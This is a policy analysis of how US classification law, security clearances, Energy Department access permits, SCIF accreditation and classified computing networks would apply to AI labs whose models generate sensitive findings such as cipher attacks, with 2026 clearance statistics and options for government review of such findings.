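A hypothetical lab has two cryptography teams. The contract team works for the NSA under a classification guide that makes attacks on a particular cipher Top Secret. The commercial team has no clearances and tests the lab's models on published mathematics. Both teams find the same attack on that cipher in the same week.

The contract team's write-up is Top Secret from the first draft. The commercial team's notes can contain the same equations and still be an unclassified trade secret, because the lab paid for the work and nobody on the team restated government information.

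If a research director with a clearance reads the commercial notes and recognizes the attack, the company has reason to believe that the notes may need classification, so it must protect them and send them to the NSA. Members of the commercial team could lose access to their own work, and the director couldn't tell them why. Even asking them to stop might reveal that the attack works.

Under the contractor rule, the NSA should return the notes unclassified, but the lab may have to prove that the notes were not based on the contract team's secrets. Access logs and dated notes would help. The lab's case would be weaker if the director had attended both teams' planning meetings and suggested what the commercial team should try.

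A shared model could also undermine the lab's case. If the lab had trained a model on the contract team's results and the commercial team then used it, the commercial team could have learned the secret from the model without ever meeting the contract team. A careful lab would give the contract team its own copy of the model and never train the commercial version on that team's work.

Even if the NSA returned the notes, the lab might hesitate to publish them. The criminal law on cryptographic information would still pose some risk, and the contract team couldn't publicly confirm the result or correct mistakes in it.

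### What if the lab and the government fall out?

A contract gives the government this kind of control only while both sides are willing to work together, since a lab can decline to sign and the government can stop buying. Both sides' choices mattered in the Pentagon's early 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

The government cut off federal use of Anthropic's products and told a court in March that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security," according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The government's reasons included a breakdown of trust and the opacity of AI development, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*.

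The litigation continued after Anthropic won in court in August. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and others urged the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the company's challenge there, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request implies that a smaller panel had already ruled against the company.

If no agency will work with a lab, the lab has no government sponsor for a facility clearance. DCSA can end an existing clearance once the company no longer needs access to classified information, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Employees would still have to keep the secrets they had learned, but the lab's new research would belong to the lab, which would no longer have a contractor's duty to submit findings.

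The government could therefore lose this control over a lab when it trusts the lab least. Within months of the dispute, officials needed Anthropic's cooperation on the encryption weaknesses, and no publicly known contract covered them.

### Could an access permit replace the contract?

The Energy Department can share some nuclear secrets with a private company that has no government contract. The rules, in eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, date from 1976 and cover civil uses of atomic energy. The company applies for its own permit. It only has to show a potential use in its business to see most Confidential data, but it has to show that it needs Secret data and explain why in detail.

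A permit normally lasts two years. Each employee who will see the data also needs an individual authorization, because the permit doesn't clear anyone personally. Foreign corporations and individuals who aren't US citizens can't apply.

These permits would be of little use to an AI lab that wants to check a model's answers about bombs, because they exclude weapon design and all Top Secret information. Data on separating uranium isotopes is available mainly to companies that could plausibly help build or run an enrichment plant, make the equipment, or use centrifuges in their business.

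The department also asks for a good deal in return. Every permit holder gives up the right to compensation if the government imposes a secrecy order on an invention that results from the access. The department, for its part, waives its own rights to such inventions. Companies with isotope-separation permits accept much more:

- They report to the department every quarter on work that may interest it.
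- They let its staff inspect their experimental equipment and technical data.
- They license relevant inventions to the government, and to others at its request, for reasonable royalties.
- They agree not to share Restricted Data with people the department hasn't approved, including data they developed themselves under the permit.

These conditions apply even if the company doesn't want any of the department's data. The permit thus gives the government, by agreement, much of the control over private centrifuge research that the Atomic Energy Commission failed to impose by regulation in the 1960s.

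Something similar could work for AI. An agency could list narrow categories of information, such as known methods of attacking certain ciphers or the warning signs of a biological weapons program, and let qualified labs apply for permits to see it. Labs would use the information to test their models and fix weaknesses. Permits would be based on a lab's own need for the information, so a lab wouldn't have to find an agency that wanted to buy something, and a start-up could apply on the same terms as OpenAI.

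In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest measures such as sharing intelligence with AI developers and giving them more access to the government's personnel vetting. They present these as voluntary and expect them to improve security only in targeted areas. A permit could add enforceable duties to protect the information.

The main danger is that an AI permit would copy the isotope-separation terms too closely. A centrifuge company might be able to manage a condition covering everything it developed "as a result of" access, but an AI lab could find it hard to prove that a later improvement to a general-purpose model did not draw on a classified briefing. A better permit would cover only the listed information and results that reveal it, exclude general training methods, and provide compensation for the lab's financial losses from a secrecy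 order.

The government might not need a new law to try this. The industrial security rule allows an agency to sponsor a company for an "agreement" as well as a contract. The agency could argue that it needs labs to test their models to protect the government, and use a no-money agreement, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with private fusion researchers around 1970. A true permit, which a lab could request for its own business reasons, would probably require changes to the industrial security rule and to the executive order's definition of need to know.

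## Which lab employees could get a clearance, and how long would it take?

Most US citizens at an AI lab could probably get a clearance if their work for an agency required one. Clearing a contractor's employee takes more than six months on average. Noncitizen employees can't get a clearance at any level, and for many labs that would be a bigger problem than the wait. Company-level approval doesn't help them, because each person who sees classified information must be cleared individually.

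### One engineer's path

An engineer can't apply for a clearance alone. If a lab wants to put an engineer on a codebreaking contract for the NSA, for example, the lab has to sponsor the application and show that the job requires classified information. The lab also can't get its whole research staff cleared in case they are needed later. Jones writes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the industrial security rule limits requests to the minimum number of people necessary and forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees."

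The engineer then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts and drug use. Errors can delay the process, because investigators reject 2.9 percent of submissions and each rejection takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the interagency body that oversees changes to the vetting system.

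Next, the investigating agency, usually DCSA, checks the engineer's criminal, financial and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the engineer and people such as colleagues and neighbors. An adjudicator then uses the results to decide whether the engineer is eligible.

The engineer may be able to start sooner with temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance. The government can grant it if the early checks turn up nothing adverse, normally for no more than a year. But an interim Top Secret clearance covers Restricted Data and communications security information only up to the Secret level, and only if the person also has a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation. On a codebreaking contract, an interim clearance might therefore let the engineer attend some meetings but not do the main work. The government can withdraw an interim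 clearance, and the engineer has no right to appeal.

After approval, computers keep searching criminal, financial and other records for new problems, which is called continuous vetting. DCSA stopped accepting requests for most of the old periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 enrollments in continuous vetting from industry. Contractors complained at a government meeting that an unresolved alert from these searches can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that DCSA gives no reliable date for resolving it. At the Department of Homeland Security, reviewing an alert takes 13 days on average, according to ExecutiveGov.

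### Which clearance would the engineer need?

Who could get a clearance, and how long it would take, depends on the type of information. The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, because it controls most nuclear secrets. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) explains that L requires the same tier of investigation as Secret, and Q the same tier as Top Secret.

| Approval | What the holder may see, with a need to know | Tier of investigation |
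|---|---|---|
| Secret | National security information up to Secret | Moderate |
| Top Secret | National security information up to Top Secret | High |
| Compartmented access (SCI) | Particular intelligence programs, each with its own approval | High |
| L | Secret national security information and Confidential Restricted Data | Moderate |
| Q | Top Secret national security information and Restricted Data up to Top Secret | High |

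Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers a particular body of intelligence and isn't a level above Top Secret. An agency nominates someone for access, and the agency responsible for the intelligence decides and may require a polygraph test. An engineer working on the cipher weakness (b) would probably need Top Secret and SCI access, while someone checking a model's nuclear design answers (a) would need a Q clearance.

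The extra approval can be slow. At the March 2026 meeting that ISOO recorded, a contractors' representative said problems with SCI nominations had gone unresolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, so at least some of the delay seems avoidable.

### How long does it take in 2026?

Officials publish several similar-sounding figures for clearance times, but they measure different things. Some cover only the investigation, and many leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The table's government-wide figures cover the Moderate and High tiers, which also include some jobs that don't involve classified information.

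| What the figure measures | Secret or Moderate | Top Secret or High | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, reported in September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |
| Contractors, whole process, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | Fastest 90 percent |
| Government-wide, whole process, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90 percent |
| DCSA investigation only, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | All |
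| DCSA investigation only, April to June 2026 | 49 days | 67 days | Fastest 90 percent |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days | Agencies that reported |

The first row is the best guide for an AI lab because, according to ClearanceJobs, the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits, whose cases move at a different speed. The older contractor figures in the second row come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Clearances appear to have slowed since then partly because the newer figures count every case, so the comparison doesn't show how much the process itself slowed.

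For contractors, the final decision now takes longer than the investigation. A Top Secret case averages 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. In March 2026, a DCSA official explained that investigators had worked through their backlog and sent many cases to the adjudicators, who had 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases waiting.

The investigators' backlog has since grown again, from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the April-to-June quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report gives 121,000 for that quarter and doesn't explain the difference. The council attributes the increase partly to military hiring and partly to alerts from continuous vetting that need a human investigator.

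The times for preliminary decisions in the last row look encouraging, but they combine government employees with contractors, and Jones warns against treating them as the wait for a contractor's interim clearance. No current figure for that wait appears to be public. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024) gave an average of about a week across the Defense Department. The Energy Department took 96 days for an initial Secret-level case in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

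All these numbers may be unreliable. GAO checked a sample of timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 86 percent of them inaccurate, mostly because agencies had used the wrong calculation method. Agencies say they corrected the method for data collected from fiscal 2025 onward.

Someone who already holds a clearance can move much faster. Transferring a clearance within the Defense Department takes about two days, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that transfers between agencies can take weeks or months. A lab that needs cleared staff quickly would do better to hire a few former NSA mathematicians than to sponsor its current employees.

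### What could count against an AI researcher?

Adjudicators apply the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4, which took effect in 2017. They are supposed to judge the whole person rather than add up faults, but they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Five guidelines are especially relevant to technology staff.

**Foreign influence** would probably cause the most trouble. Relatives, close friends, property or investments abroad can raise a concern if a foreign government could use them to pressure the applicant. An adjudicator considers which country is involved, how close the relationship is, and whether the applicant's ties to the United States are strong enough that he or she would put US interests first in a conflict. An engineer with a cousin in Canada has little to worry about, but one who calls parents in Beijing every week faces a heavy burden, even after twenty years as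 an American, because the Chinese government could threaten the parents however loyal the engineer is.

**Foreign preference** is about what the applicant has done for another country. Dual citizenship isn't disqualifying by itself, and applicants no longer have to give up a foreign passport. Hiding one counts against them, though, and a job with a foreign government could too. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China has used its Thousand Talents Program to attract AI researchers, so a past application to such a program would need a careful explanation.

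**Drug use** may exclude or deter more people in San Francisco than in most places. Past use matters less with time, and applicants can help their case by showing a period of abstinence and signing a promise not to use drugs again. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others discount anything more than a few years old. Some agencies occasionally make exceptions for people they badly need, but without consistent standards.

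Marijuana causes particular confusion because most states allow some use but federal law doesn't. In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational use was relevant but shouldn't decide a case by itself. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up marijuana's move to a less restricted legal category. The drug guideline doesn't appear to have changed since then, and the new category wouldn't make recreational use legal under federal law. An engineer who stopped using marijuana two years ago may well get a clearance, but one who intends to keep using it will not.

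**Financial** concerns usually involve unpaid debts or taxes. Applicants can address them by showing that illness or a layoff caused the debt and that they are repaying it. AI researchers are more likely to have become rich suddenly. Unexplained wealth is a warning sign of bribery, but money from selling company shares is easy to explain if the sale is documented.

**Outside activities** can include paid or volunteer work for a foreign organization, or for an American group that publishes on defense or protected technology. Advising a friend's start-up in London might therefore need review. The applicant can usually resolve the matter by disclosing the activity and giving it up if officials object.

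Lying about any of this is often worse than the original conduct, because it raises a separate concern about honesty and can be a crime.

### What happens if the answer is no?

The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals said at the March 2026 meeting that about 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. AI researchers might do somewhat worse, since more of them have relatives abroad. The figure also excludes people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

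Before denying a contractor's employee a clearance, the government must send a statement of reasons, and the employee can then answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In the year before the meeting, the office's lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 (about 9%) as factually or legally wrong.

Contractors' employees have this right largely because of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive who lost his clearance in the 1950s over alleged associations with communists. He never got to question the informants. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood this way. The next year, President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing.

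Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988, courts have generally refused to second-guess the judgment that a person is a security risk. Ann Stehney, a mathematician at a research center that worked for the NSA, lost access to classified information after refusing a polygraph test, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit in 1996. Cryptographers at an AI lab could be in much the same position.

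### Why can't foreign employees get one?

Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as citizens by birth, but permanent residents don't qualify, no matter how long they have lived in the country. Export control rules are less strict and treat permanent residents like citizens.

The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency can request for a non-citizen with a rare skill that is urgently needed for a particular contract. The authorization covers only specified information, at Secret or below, that the United States could release to the person's own country. It doesn't cover Restricted Data, communications security information or intelligence, so it would be nearly useless for the cipher weakness (b) or the nuclear design detail (a). It might allow a British biologist to help with a narrow project on the pathogen protocol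 (c), if investigators could check enough of the biologist's past.

No AI lab publishes the share of its researchers who aren't US citizens. The closest figure comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites the estimate, says the big labs have probably recruited heavily from this group. But the 70 percent includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who couldn't get a clearance must be lower, perhaps much lower.

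Naturalization is a slow solution. Permanent residents usually need five years before they can apply for citizenship, and many researchers on work visas are still waiting for permanent residency. Oschinski (2025) warned in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* that immigration waits were growing.

### How many of a 40-person team could start?

A hypothetical lab wants to clear its 40-person cryptography team for a Top Secret codebreaking contract that also involves SCI. The lab already has its facility clearance. The other assumptions are guesses, except where the published figures above support them:

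- Sixteen people aren't citizens.
- Two of the 24 citizens already have the right clearance and SCI access, which the NSA accepts immediately.
- Two citizens decline to apply, because of recent drug use or because they don't want the obligations.
- The other 20 apply on the first day. Ten receive interim Top Secret clearances within three months.
- Six of those ten have final clearances after six months. Of the 20 applicants, 14 have them after ten months and 18 after a year, which roughly fits the average of 243 days.
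- SCI access takes another two months after the final clearance.

| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can start some Top Secret work | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Can start the SCI codebreaking work | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Can't start any Top Secret work | 28 | 28 | 20 |

For the first six months, the project would depend on two people. After a year, half the team could do some of the work, but citizenship would still exclude most of the rest.

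The result depends more on citizenship than on processing speed. If the government met its 75-day target for High-tier cases, most of the 20 applicants could have final clearances within three months, but the 16 non-citizens wouldn't benefit. If 24 of the team weren't citizens and processing times stayed the same, only about 13 people could start any Top Secret work after a year.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests that agencies recruit outside experts before a crisis, clear them, and let them stay in their normal jobs until needed. This would remove much of the delay. Since a lab can't get its staff cleared in advance on its own, an agency would have to start the process and pay more than $5,000 for each new Top Secret clearance.

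### What does a clearance cost its holder?

Employees pay nothing for a clearance, but everyone who receives access must sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. Under the agreement, the government can seek a court order against a planned disclosure and can claim any money the person makes from one.

People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) must also submit writing for government review before showing it to anyone uncleared if it contains SCI, describes the activities behind it or may derive from it. A cryptographer who left an NSA contract and wrote a paper about a cipher related to that work might therefore need approval, even if the result came entirely from later work at a university. A month-long review can make the author miss a conference deadline.

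The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, though he had promised to. The government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had broken a duty of trust and had to hand over the profits. Three justices dissented.

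Under *Snepp*, the government can hold a cleared researcher to a signed promise to submit writing for review before publication, which avoids much of the law on prior restraint. It would struggle to stop an uncleared researcher from publishing an independent discovery. Snepp worked for the CIA rather than a contractor, but a court would probably treat a lab employee's SCI agreement much the same way. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the review system's standards were too vague and its delays too long.

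Cleared employees must also report personal foreign travel in advance and any close or continuing relationships with foreigners. An engineer would have to report a close friendship with a German colleague, for example, but not casual contact. Someone with a Top Secret clearance must also report a foreign bank account, a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days, and an unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

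Changing jobs also becomes harder. An employee who moves to a lab without a facility clearance loses access to classified information but must still keep what they know secret. Their old eligibility can help if another cleared company hires them soon, but after 24 months without access they generally need a new clearance.

Secrecy also limits whom employees can tell about a problem. A cleared employee who thinks a classified project is dangerous can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and the law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation. The employee can't share the details with a journalist, an outside safety researcher or an uncleared member of the lab's board.

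Proving that a clearance was revoked in retaliation can be very difficult. In 2008 the Energy Department revoked the clearance of Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist who had publicly criticized US foreign policy and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. He sued, alleging that the department had punished him for protected speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that his claim couldn't succeed because judges would have had to review the merits of the department's reasons, which they can't do.

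### Could labs vet foreign staff instead of excluding them?

In the July 2026 Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel argue that labs should judge foreign employees by their access and conduct rather than bar them by nationality. Their model is the technology control plan, a set of procedures that companies in other industries use to keep export-controlled material away from people who lack permission to see it.

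Checks would become stricter as access became more dangerous:

1. Most employees would go through only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists.
2. People who query unreleased models, or test them for biological or cyber dangers, would answer questions about travel, business interests and contacts in countries of concern.
3. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

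The lab would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. A capable model may generate controlled information that was not in any file, so recording who opened controlled files, as an ordinary company can, would not capture every disclosure.

California law is one obstacle, because an employee whose employer hires an outside firm to investigate them has a right to know the scope of the inquiry and to request a copy of the report, which could reveal what counterintelligence investigators know. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told defense and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies, including with vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive details and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

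Even after vetting, some employees would need an export license. A lab might have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model, because the government presumptively denies licenses for them under the rules on military technology.

In January 2026, eleven senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). The senators argued that China's security laws compel citizens to help its intelligence services, and that vetting offers too little protection against a government that threatens people abroad. Lohn told the commission that China has used coercion as well as money to bring AI researchers back.

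This is a serious objection, because a background check that finds someone honest today can't predict how they would respond to a threat against their parents next year. But it also applies to naturalized Americans with parents in China, whom the clearance system considers case by case. A ban would also harm security. Lohn notes that US policies that drove foreign talent away have already helped China recruit, and a researcher dismissed by an American lab could take years of experience to a Chinese competitor.

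The proposal is weaker on fairness. A contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance gets a statement of reasons and a hearing, but a foreign engineer might lose a job because of a secret recommendation that nobody has to explain or defend. The hearings office rejects many formal statements, so some of these recommendations would probably be wrong too. Labs could reduce the harm by moving the engineer to less sensitive work, and Congress could require an independent review of the secret evidence.

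Private vetting also can't authorize anyone to read classified information. It would be most useful for findings that a lab funded itself and the government hasn't classified, such as the training method (d). A foreign researcher who passed the strictest private checks could keep improving that method but couldn't attend a classified NSA briefing for the team.

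## What would a secure facility and classified computing at a lab involve?

A lab with a facility clearance and cleared staff still can't do classified work on its own premises until the government approves a room and the computers inside it. Building a room for reading, discussion and small tests is manageable. Training a frontier model under the same rules would be far harder, and no lab appears to have done it. In either case, the approval covers only material inside the approved space, and the lab's ordinary servers may still hold the model that produced a finding and the notes that describe it.

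### A closed area or a SCIF?

The kind of information determines what the lab has to build. A government-approved safe is enough for a few Secret documents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* also lets contractors use vaults or "open storage areas," rooms where they can leave classified material out on desks and servers. Officials used to call these rooms closed areas, according to DCSA.

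The Code of Federal Regulations' *Open storage areas* sets modest building rules for a closed area. The walls, floor and ceiling must be permanent and built so that any break-in would leave visible signs. The doors must be solid, the entrance must have an approved combination lock, and the contractor must cover any window that would let outsiders watch the work. The rule doesn't require soundproofing or radio shielding, so a lab could probably convert an ordinary office or server room.

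Contractors can now approve additional closed areas themselves, but only at a site where DCSA has already approved one and that has had a run of satisfactory security reviews. A lab new to classified work would therefore have to wait for DCSA's approval.

A closed area can hold Secret and Top Secret material, but not sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCI in Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Under the directive, people may store, process, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited facility, called a SCIF. A team working with the NSA on the cipher weakness (b) would probably need a SCIF, but a project that used only Secret information about pathogens (c) might not.

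### From sponsor to accreditation

A SCIF goes through roughly these stages:

1. **Sponsorship.** An accrediting official from an intelligence agency has to sponsor the project before planning begins. For a company, sponsorship usually comes with a contract, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required for the construction*, a builder's guide.
2. **Concept approval.** The lab and the agency decide where the room will be and what people will do there. SAME's *Concept to Clearance* (2026), a presentation from a society of military engineers, puts a risk assessment and a checklist on stray electronic signals before this approval.
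3. **Construction security plan.** The plan covers who may enter the site and how the builders protect the drawings. The official must approve it before the lab awards the construction contract.
4. **Building.** The room needs protection against break-ins, eavesdropping and, where a specialist finds a risk, signals that leak from its equipment.
5. **Inspection and accreditation.** The official or a delegate inspects the room and reviews its operating procedures and emergency plan. The official can also order a search for listening devices. The accreditation letter states whether people may hold discussions in the room and leave papers out.
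6. **Re-inspection.** The agency checks the room periodically. A major alteration, a new threat or more sensitive work means accrediting it again, under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010).

The construction is fairly ordinary. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) describes a standard wall that runs from the true floor to the true ceiling and has three layers of wallboard, sound-absorbing fill and sealed edges. If staff will leave papers out and the building has little other security, builders add metal mesh or plywood. Foil inside the wall can block radio signals.

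Only American companies may build the facility, preferably using US citizens. Permanent residents may also do the work, though they cannot get a clearance to use the facility.

The standards don't give a price or a timetable, and no official average for private SCIFs appears to be public. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) says that adding radio shielding after construction costs significantly more than including it from the start. The cost also depends on the sponsor, because some ask for more than others. The U.S. Marine Corps' *USMC Intelligence Community Directive 705 Facility Pre-Construction and Accreditation Process* (2023) cites a Navy directive that makes radio countermeasures mandatory for new facilities.

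A lab can save money by choosing a building that already has guards and controlled entrances, because the official may then accept simpler walls and a slower alarm response. Existing brick or concrete walls may also qualify. A prefabricated room could save time, but according to the specifications, it may need modification even if the manufacturer claims otherwise. The schedule depends heavily on the sponsor, who must approve the concept, the security plan and the final design before construction starts.

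A lab that only needs occasional briefings can instead use a temporary secure working area. Staff can discuss and process SCI there for less than 40 hours a month, but can't store it.

### Could the lab share someone else's SCIF?

Sharing an existing SCIF is probably the cheapest way to begin. If a SCIF meets the standards without a waiver, other intelligence agencies must accept its accreditation. An agency that wants to put its lab project in another contractor's SCIF can sign a co-use agreement with the agency responsible for that room. The incoming agency accepts the existing accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. If both agencies consent, it can move in before the paperwork is finished.

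The lab may not need an agreement for a single meeting, because the SCIF's security officer can let other organizations use a conference room occasionally. The SCIF can also hold their material for up to seven days, which might be enough for an urgent briefing on a cipher attack.

Sharing another organization's secure facility is less suitable for daily research. The lab's team would have to travel there, work around the host's schedule and keep its material from people without access to the same program. The host might also be a competitor.

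### Approving the computers

Even in an accredited room, each computer system needs its own authorization to operate before it can handle classified information. The authorization is a government official's written decision that the risk of running that system at a stated classification level is acceptable. The lab describes the system's hardware, software, users and connections. Assessors test the safeguards, and the official either accepts the remaining risk or asks for changes. The lab must keep monitoring the system afterward, and a major change to it can require a new decision.

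A computer with no outside connections is the simplest case. Connecting it to a classified government network also requires the network owner's approval, because a weakness at the lab could expose everyone else on the network.

A classified cloud region is a separate group of data centers for government work. The cloud company gets the buildings, hardware and basic services approved, and each customer then seeks approval for what it adds. The Pentagon sorts these environments by "impact level." According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Level 5 is the highest for controlled but unclassified information, Level 6 covers classified work, and Level 7 is for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official" term and associates Level 6 with Secret data.

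### Which models already run on classified networks?

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Breaking Defense described all eight companies' AI as approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson said some contracts weren't final, and DefenseScoop couldn't establish whether every company had full authorization.

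The models the Pentagon actually uses are better evidence. Anthropic's Claude was the first of its main commercial models to enter classified work, through the software company Palantir. After the dispute over military uses, the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90 percent of the work had moved by September. By then, users of Palantir's Maven system were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

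A model can also run on a government machine with no link to the internet. In May 2025 a company representative and armed guards carried the weights of OpenAI's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The weights were for use on Venado, a supercomputer on an isolated classified network.

Approval can take longer than a company expects, even for unclassified work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the military's unclassified AI platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

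The approved version may also do less than the public one. An official told Vincent that the platform didn't let users build agents or connect the models to their own software. The official said work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Lab researchers who moved into a classified enclave could lose similar tools, at least at first.

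### Why is training a frontier model inside so much harder?

All of these networks run finished models. A few racks of chips may be enough for a small team to query a model, and the team can bring in a new version every few months. Frontier training can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a secure area for training would have to be a whole data center, perhaps several.

The supply chain would also be a problem. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes contractors inspecting every item that goes into a SCIF, even bags of screws, and then keeping it in secure storage. Handling a training cluster's chips, cables and cooling equipment this way would be an enormous job, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. A lab might persuade officials to accept spot checks, but the officials would have to decide how much risk to take with hardware they couldn't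 fully inspect.

People would be harder to replace than equipment. Engineers watch a training run around the clock, and technicians constantly swap failed parts. ODNI requires construction workers who enter a working SCIF to have clearances or cleared escorts, and officials would probably expect the same of technicians. Many of the researchers who understand the training code couldn't get clearances because they aren't citizens.

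Those researchers also change the code frequently, using software from outside suppliers and the public internet. On an isolated network, someone has to check each update before bringing it in and review anything going out, including the error messages an uncleared colleague might need to fix a fault. If the run used several sites, the links between them would need government-approved encryption fast enough to handle a huge flow of data.

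The government could overcome these problems with enough money and time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities meant to withstand the most advanced state attackers, with sharply separated systems and devices that let data travel in only one direction. But the design is for running trained models, not training them. A more realistic compromise for the next few years is to train a general model outside the secure facility, then train a copy further on classified data inside it. This would protect the agency's data and the changes to that copy, but not the methods used to develop the original model.

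### Three ways to examine a dangerous finding

If a lab's model produces an attack on a cipher, government officials who want to know whether the attack works could visit the lab, ask for a copy of the model, or send people to work with the lab's cleared staff in a secure enclave on site.

| Arrangement | What it protects best | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff visit the lab | The company's weights, which stay on its own servers | The officials' questions, through uncleared staff or the lab's logs |
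| The model goes to a government network | The officials' questions and the model's answers | The company's trade secrets, because the government now holds the weights |
| A cleared team works in an enclave at the lab | Conversations between officials and the lab's experts | Ideas that cleared staff take back to their ordinary work |

**A visit** is the quickest option. The officials can use the newest model, and the people who found the attack can explain it whether or not they have clearances. But the officials can't say which military systems depend on the cipher or whether the NSA already knew of the weakness, and a very specific question could reveal either fact. If an official typed a secret into the lab's ordinary system, the lab might have to isolate every machine that stored it.

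The lab should also ask who will receive the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A written agreement could limit who sees the attack.

**A government network** gives officials the most freedom to use secrets in their tests, which is why it suited the nuclear testing of Claude. The company gives up more, because it has to trust another organization with its weights and may learn little about the results. The NSA could also use its copy to improve the attack without telling the company.

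The model tested may also differ from the product the public uses. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from the system a company builds around it. A model running by itself on a government computer may lack the filters and tools in the customer version, so the tests could overstate some dangers and miss others.

**An enclave** works best when each side knows something the other needs. For example, a lab researcher can explain the attack, and an NSA mathematician can say which variants matter. The weights can stay on the lab's premises, and the team can run a copy in the enclave if it has enough chips. But an enclave takes the longest to prepare because it needs cleared people, an accredited room and authorized computers.

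For an urgent finding, a lab and an agency would probably do best to start with a visit and use a borrowed SCIF for the few conversations that involve secrets. A permanent enclave makes more sense if the lab expects to make such findings regularly.

None of the three removes the original weights and notes from the lab's ordinary systems, where a spy could still steal them. The lab can delete spare copies and restrict access to the rest, but it doesn't have to do either to get the enclave accredited.

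### How much does accreditation help against theft?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels for protecting models against increasingly capable attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. A summary of the same name from Irregular, a co-author's company, says the study identified 38 distinct attack methods.

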